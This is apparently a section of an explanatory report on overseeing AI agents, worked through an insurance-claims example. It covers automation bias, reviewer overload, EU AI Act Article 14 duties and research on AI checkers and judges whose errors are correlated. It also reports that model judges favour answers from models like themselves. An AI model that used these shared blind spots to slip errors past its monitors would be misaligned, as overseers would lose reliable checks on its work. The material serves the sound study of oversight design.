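*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. An algorithm's risk score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and under some conditions it widened the racial disparity between defendants. The paper also cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Distrust doesn't prevent the problem either, since the Greek teachers distrusted the AI but still left its harsh marks partly uncorrected.

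The evidence is more mixed than these examples suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. When experts did a task resembling their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for an office with experienced handlers, though experts who know they are being studied may check more carefully than they normally would. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual, so there is little direct evidence of how people oversee agents at work.

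### Acting in time

Someone who has only been monitoring a system needs time to understand its current state before taking over. Bainbridge reported that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly step in has to act on very little information. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised relying on automatic responses, and not building the plant if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

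Agents can also produce more than people can review. If the insurance agent settles 1,000 claims in a morning, a handler who spends 15 minutes on each will need more than six working weeks to check them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

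Unlike a power station, an insurance office can wait. It could hold large payments until a handler has reviewed them and let small ones through, since it can correct most small mistakes later. The amount of review needed depends on more than the agent's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 claims, the extra reviews would take 24 hours of the handler's time.

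### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which may not include an agent that settles household claims. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

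- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For systems under Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as August 2028.

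Article 14 corresponds fairly closely to the four premises, but it is weakest on attention. A handler who knows about automation bias may still have 40 files to clear by five o'clock, and telling people to be sceptical of an AI's advice hasn't reliably improved their decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems and so neglecting two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. For example, the insurance office, rather than the agent's supplier, decides how many claims a handler must check in a day.

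### AI checkers that miss the same mistakes

An AI checker doesn't get bored, and it can read every file as soon as the agent has finished. The main worry is that it may misjudge the same claims as the agent or another checker.

Suppose the office adds two AI checkers, and each misses 20% of the agent's 60 mistakes, or 12. If they miss mistakes independently, the second checker misses 20% of the 12 that the first missed, so about 2.4 get past both. If it instead misses 80% of those 12, about 9.6 get past both. At $200 a mistake, the second checker is worth $1,920 if the misses are independent, but only $480 if they overlap this much.

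Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. It rearranges the definition of error correlation:

`missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))`

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the shares of mistakes that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Each checker misses | Correlation | Of 60 mistakes, number that slip past both |
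|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 9.6 |
| 15% | 0.36 | 4.1 |

Research on language models suggests that the office shouldn't count on a correlation of 0. In the comparison described earlier, from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time in one set of 71 models. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

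When the office can only approve or refuse a claim, two checkers that are both wrong always agree, so the important measure is how often both are wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a broader measure of agreement, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

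This similarity affects how AI models judge each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A checker built on the same model as the insurance agent may therefore miss far more than 20% of the agent's mistakes.

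The highest correlation comes from a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after removing the questions where this seemed likely.

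The comparison with people has two weaknesses. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast, so two forecasters' errors move together whenever an event surprises both. Suppose two people know nothing about the questions, and their guesses vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. The human range also may not be comparable, because it came from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions. The study is good evidence that the three models were poor substitutes for three independent forecasters, but weaker evidence that they were much more alike than three people would have been.

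### More checkers, or more varied ones

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

`effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)`

The nine AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. Under this formula, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent votes, where ρ is the average error correlation. With a correlation of 0.39, the limit is about 2.6.

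In a study by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing checkers from different model families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. The study had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

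The table above shows why the gain is modest. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 prevents about one of the office's mistakes in 60. Keeping it at 0.36 but using checkers that each miss 15% instead of 20% prevents nearly two. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to extract these judgements from the models' internal activity, so the figures may differ for checkers that give written answers.

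*SynthAVE* (2026) is more favourable to mixing. Its 21 AI judges, which combined different models and prompts, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. The two results are compatible. If the office is going to pay for a second checker, a model from another family is a sensible choice, but its errors won't necessarily be independent of the first model's. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair, so the office would learn more by testing a particular pair on claims the auditor has already settled.

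Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no auditor. They ask each model about a statement and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. The office could ask its checkers whether a claim should be paid and, in a separate session, whether it should be refused. The test can't expose errors that checkers make consistently, such as when two checkers always answer that the policy excludes burst pipes.

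### Hard cases and tempting answers

Some of the overlap may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being nearly right.

Difficulty alone could produce the worst case in the insurance office, even if the two checkers had nothing in common except the claims they read. Suppose 15 of the agent's 60 mistakes are hard to spot and the other 45 are obvious. Each checker catches every obvious mistake and has an independent 80% chance of missing each hard one. On average, each then misses 12 of the 60 and both miss 9.6, so the second checker misses 80% of what the first missed.

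The evidence is mixed on whether difficulty explains why models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models make more similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates. After it subtracted the average error on each question, the models' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from −0.010 to 0.032. The shared error was therefore tied to particular questions, which could be because those questions were misleading or because the models had learned the same wrong facts. Mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause, since removing the suspect questions changed the average error by only about 5%.

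Tempting wrong answers also seem to play a part. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), models' answers to reading-comprehension questions identified the wrong option people chose most often in 53.9% of cases, compared with 34.9% by chance. *ADAGE* (2026) reports that more than half of models' wrong answers to questions about Amharic proverbs fell on the same wrong option, compared with a third if they had been spread evenly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if ten models guessed at random among three wrong options, the most popular option would be chosen by 49% of them on average.

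When both checkers miss the same mistakes, the remedy depends on the cause. If both ignore handwritten notes in the margin, a different model or a person may catch what they miss. If the file lacks a page, another reader won't help, and someone has to ask the claimant for the missing page. The auditor could find out which problem the office has by looking at a sample of the mistakes both checkers missed.

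### Combining human and AI raters

A person may be a better second checker than another AI, even if the person misses more mistakes. Suppose the first AI checker misses 20% of the agent's mistakes and a handler independently misses 30%. About 4 of the 60 mistakes would then get past both. With two AI checkers that each miss 20%, the table shows 5 getting past both at a correlation of 0.26 and 6 at 0.36.

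But the handler probably wouldn't keep that up. Once the first checker has removed 48 mistakes, only about one in 79 of the remaining claims is wrong, and the mistakes left are likely to be less obvious. Bainbridge warned that automation can make the rest of a task harder for people by taking over the easy parts. The handler needs a smaller set of claims in which mistakes are more common.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested such a division of work for Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They call the broader aim amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may outperform them. An AI rater with a search engine judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed. When confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority verdict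 replaced the AI's.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

The division worked because the AI's confidence was a good indicator of where it needed help. On the 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. People rated only about 15% of the sentences, so the method also saved most of their time. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold partly because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

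They also tested what to show people who were rating the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages raised an individual's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall. For the insurance office, this suggests showing the handler the relevant invoice and policy clause before the agent's decision.

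The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may not come entirely from the evidence. The two figures come from different rounds, and people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice. In a later round, people working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Letting them rate the uncertain sentences still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%, but seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped, and seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An office that gives its handlers this kind of help would have to retest it as they gain experience.
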